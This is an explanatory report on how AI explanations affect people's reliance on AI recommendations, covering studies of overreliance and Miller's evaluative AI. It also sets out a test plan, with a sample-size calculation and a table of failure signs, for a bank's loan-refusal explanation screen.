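In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on the participant's group, the suggestion came with no explanation or with one presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

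The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the explanation missed it. The case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Their relative AI reliance was therefore 48% and their relative self-reliance 66%. Among people without AI experience who read the text explanations, the switching rates were 77% and 73%, so the texts persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. For people with experience, the rates were 51% and 37%.

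These comparisons are exploratory. The groups with charts and texts also had a different AI from the other two groups, which may explain some of the differences between them. Still, a bank that tests text explanations only on its own technical staff could miss the people most likely to be misled.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, asking people to think first and offering a second opinion improved reliance. Feature attributions, similar examples and information about the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so there is little evidence about experienced loan officers working with a real model.

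### Showing evidence for and against each option

Miller thinks the recommendation itself is part of the problem. He compares two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. At a talk, Miller asked more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, and only three chose Bluster. Yet most decision tools work like Bluster.

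Miller proposes an approach he calls evaluative AI, in which a tool need not recommend anything. It can help the person narrow down the options, and it then shows the evidence for and against whichever ones they want to examine. He argues that experts already decide this way, using intuition to find a few likely options and then looking for evidence about each. A recommendation can make them fixate on one option. Even a counterfactual explanation doesn't solve this, because it shows why the model rejected another option but not why that option might be right.

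Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price level but not the model's answer. Overreliance was 73.9% in the first group and 53.3% in the second, while underreliance was 17.8% and 24.4%. The second group also estimated the likelihood of each price level slightly more accurately and took no longer.

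However, the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If a bank's model were right 90% of the time and the rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, hiding the recommendation would prevent about two cases of overreliance per 100 decisions but add about six of underreliance. The two effects balance when the model is right about 76% of the time, so a bank with a more accurate model could make more mistakes by copying this design.

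The evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up where 95 people explained their choices, everyone who saw evidence for all three prices got one "high"-priced house wrong because all the evidence for "medium" was positive.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated how likely each person was to have an above-average income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others got a recommendation, evidence, or both. In the condition closest to Miller's proposal, participants had to click to see the evidence for and against, and they made little use of it. Le and colleagues had shown some evidence by default, which may partly explain the different results.

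Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. This rules out routine loan applications, but the bank could try it for large or unusual ones. It doesn't suit the applicant, who is asking about a decision the bank has already made.

### A test plan for the applicant's screen

The bank should test the short panel on people like its applicants, with no training in machine learning and no connection to the bank. It should show everyone the refusal and the four recorded figures, but show the explanation only to a randomly chosen group. If the comparison group didn't see the figures, the bank couldn't tell whether people had benefited from the explanation or just from the figures.

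1. **Find the error.** Participants play an applicant and get a folder of papers. According to the papers, she earns €40,000, owes €12,000, has been in her job for two years and has never missed a payment. The bank's record wrongly includes one missed payment, which gives her a score of −0.6 instead of 0.2. The tester first asks "What would you do now?" and notes who mentions the mistake, and only then asks whether any figure is wrong.
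2. **Choose a plan.** Participants now play the original applicant, whose score is −1.4 and whose record is correct. They choose between paying her debt down to €10,000, taking a job with a new employer at €68,000, and combining a debt of €10,000 with a raise to €50,000 in her present job. Only the last plan leads to an approval, with a score of 0.1.
3. **Predict new cases.** Participants say whether the model would approve 12 other applicants, half of whom it approves. The explanation stays on the screen, since a real applicant could keep her letter.
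4. **Rate and explain.** Participants rate their satisfaction and understanding, explain the refusal in their own words, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop suggests an illusion of understanding.

Some of the 12 cases should be surprising, because people can guess the obvious ones without an explanation. For example, the model approves someone with three missed payments who earns €80,000, owes €5,000 and has been in their job for six years. It refuses someone with no debt and no missed payments who has just started a job at €18,000.

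The bank needs about 64 people in each group, or 128 in all. With that number, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people. If it is two correct answers out of 12, the test can detect an average improvement of one answer. The approximate formula for the size of each group is

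n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.5 is the difference in standard deviations. The exact calculation gives 64. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

Each person either finds the planted error or doesn't, so 64 people per group are enough to detect only a large difference, such as 40% against 65%. The bank should decide before the test which result matters most, because with this many measures, one may well improve by chance. For this screen, I would choose the share of people who find the error, because an applicant who misses it could lose a loan she should have had.

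Real applicants may find more errors than role-playing participants because they already know whether they have missed a payment, while participants have to look it up. Real applicants may also be upset and read less carefully. After launch, the bank should count how many people dispute a figure and how often they are right.

### A separate test for loan officers

Loan officers need a different test because they decide about other people. Each officer judges a set of past applications, first without the model and then with its score. In half the cases, the officer also sees the explanation with the score. The bank can then calculate the two reliance shares with and without the explanation. Alongside every score, the officer should see how often applicants with similar scores repaid, because Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added little to this kind of information.

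The applications should come from loans the developers didn't use to build the model, ideally loans made before the bank started using it. Later loans will include few people the model would have refused, so there will be little evidence of whether such people repay. Whether one borrower repays also depends partly on luck, so the set should include some applications with a wrong figure that the officer can find in the attached documents.

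Few banks can spare 128 loan officers for a test, but each officer can judge many applications. The analysis must account for the fact that decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so 20 officers judging 30 cases each provide less evidence than 600 people judging one case each. The bank should also keep the model's errors about as frequent as they are in practice, or at least adjust the results for the difference, to avoid the problem in the house-price test.

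### Signs of failure and what to change

| Sign of failure | Likely reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings go up but test scores don't | People feel they understand more than they do | Ignore the ratings, and rewrite the parts people explained wrongly in their own words |
| People with the explanation find the planted error less often | The explanation distracts them from the record | Put the figures first, ask people to confirm each one, and flag unusual entries |
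| People choose to pay the debt down to €10,000 | They treat the average approved applicant's debt as a target | Show the amount that would be enough next to the attribution |
| People choose the new job at €68,000 | They forget that it resets their years in the job | Put a warning about changing employer beside the boxes for trying other figures |
| People predict only the obvious cases correctly | They are relying on what they already knew about loans | Add the effect of each figure and two contrasting examples |
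| Officers follow wrong scores more often with the explanation | It persuades them without helping them check | Ask for their own decision first, and put the documents next to the figures |
| Officers reject right scores more often with the explanation | They find a correct reason implausible | Explain that input, and show how often the model is right in similar cases |
| Most people spend only a few seconds on the explanation | It is too long, or the result didn't surprise them | Shorten it, and save the detail for refusals and disagreements |
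| Only people with AI experience improve | The wording assumes too much | Rewrite it with people who have none, and test it on others like them |

The bank should test each revised version on new people, because earlier participants already know about the planted error. If the explanation still works no better than the four figures alone, the bank should keep the figures, the reasons the law requires and the way to ask for a review, and remove the rest.
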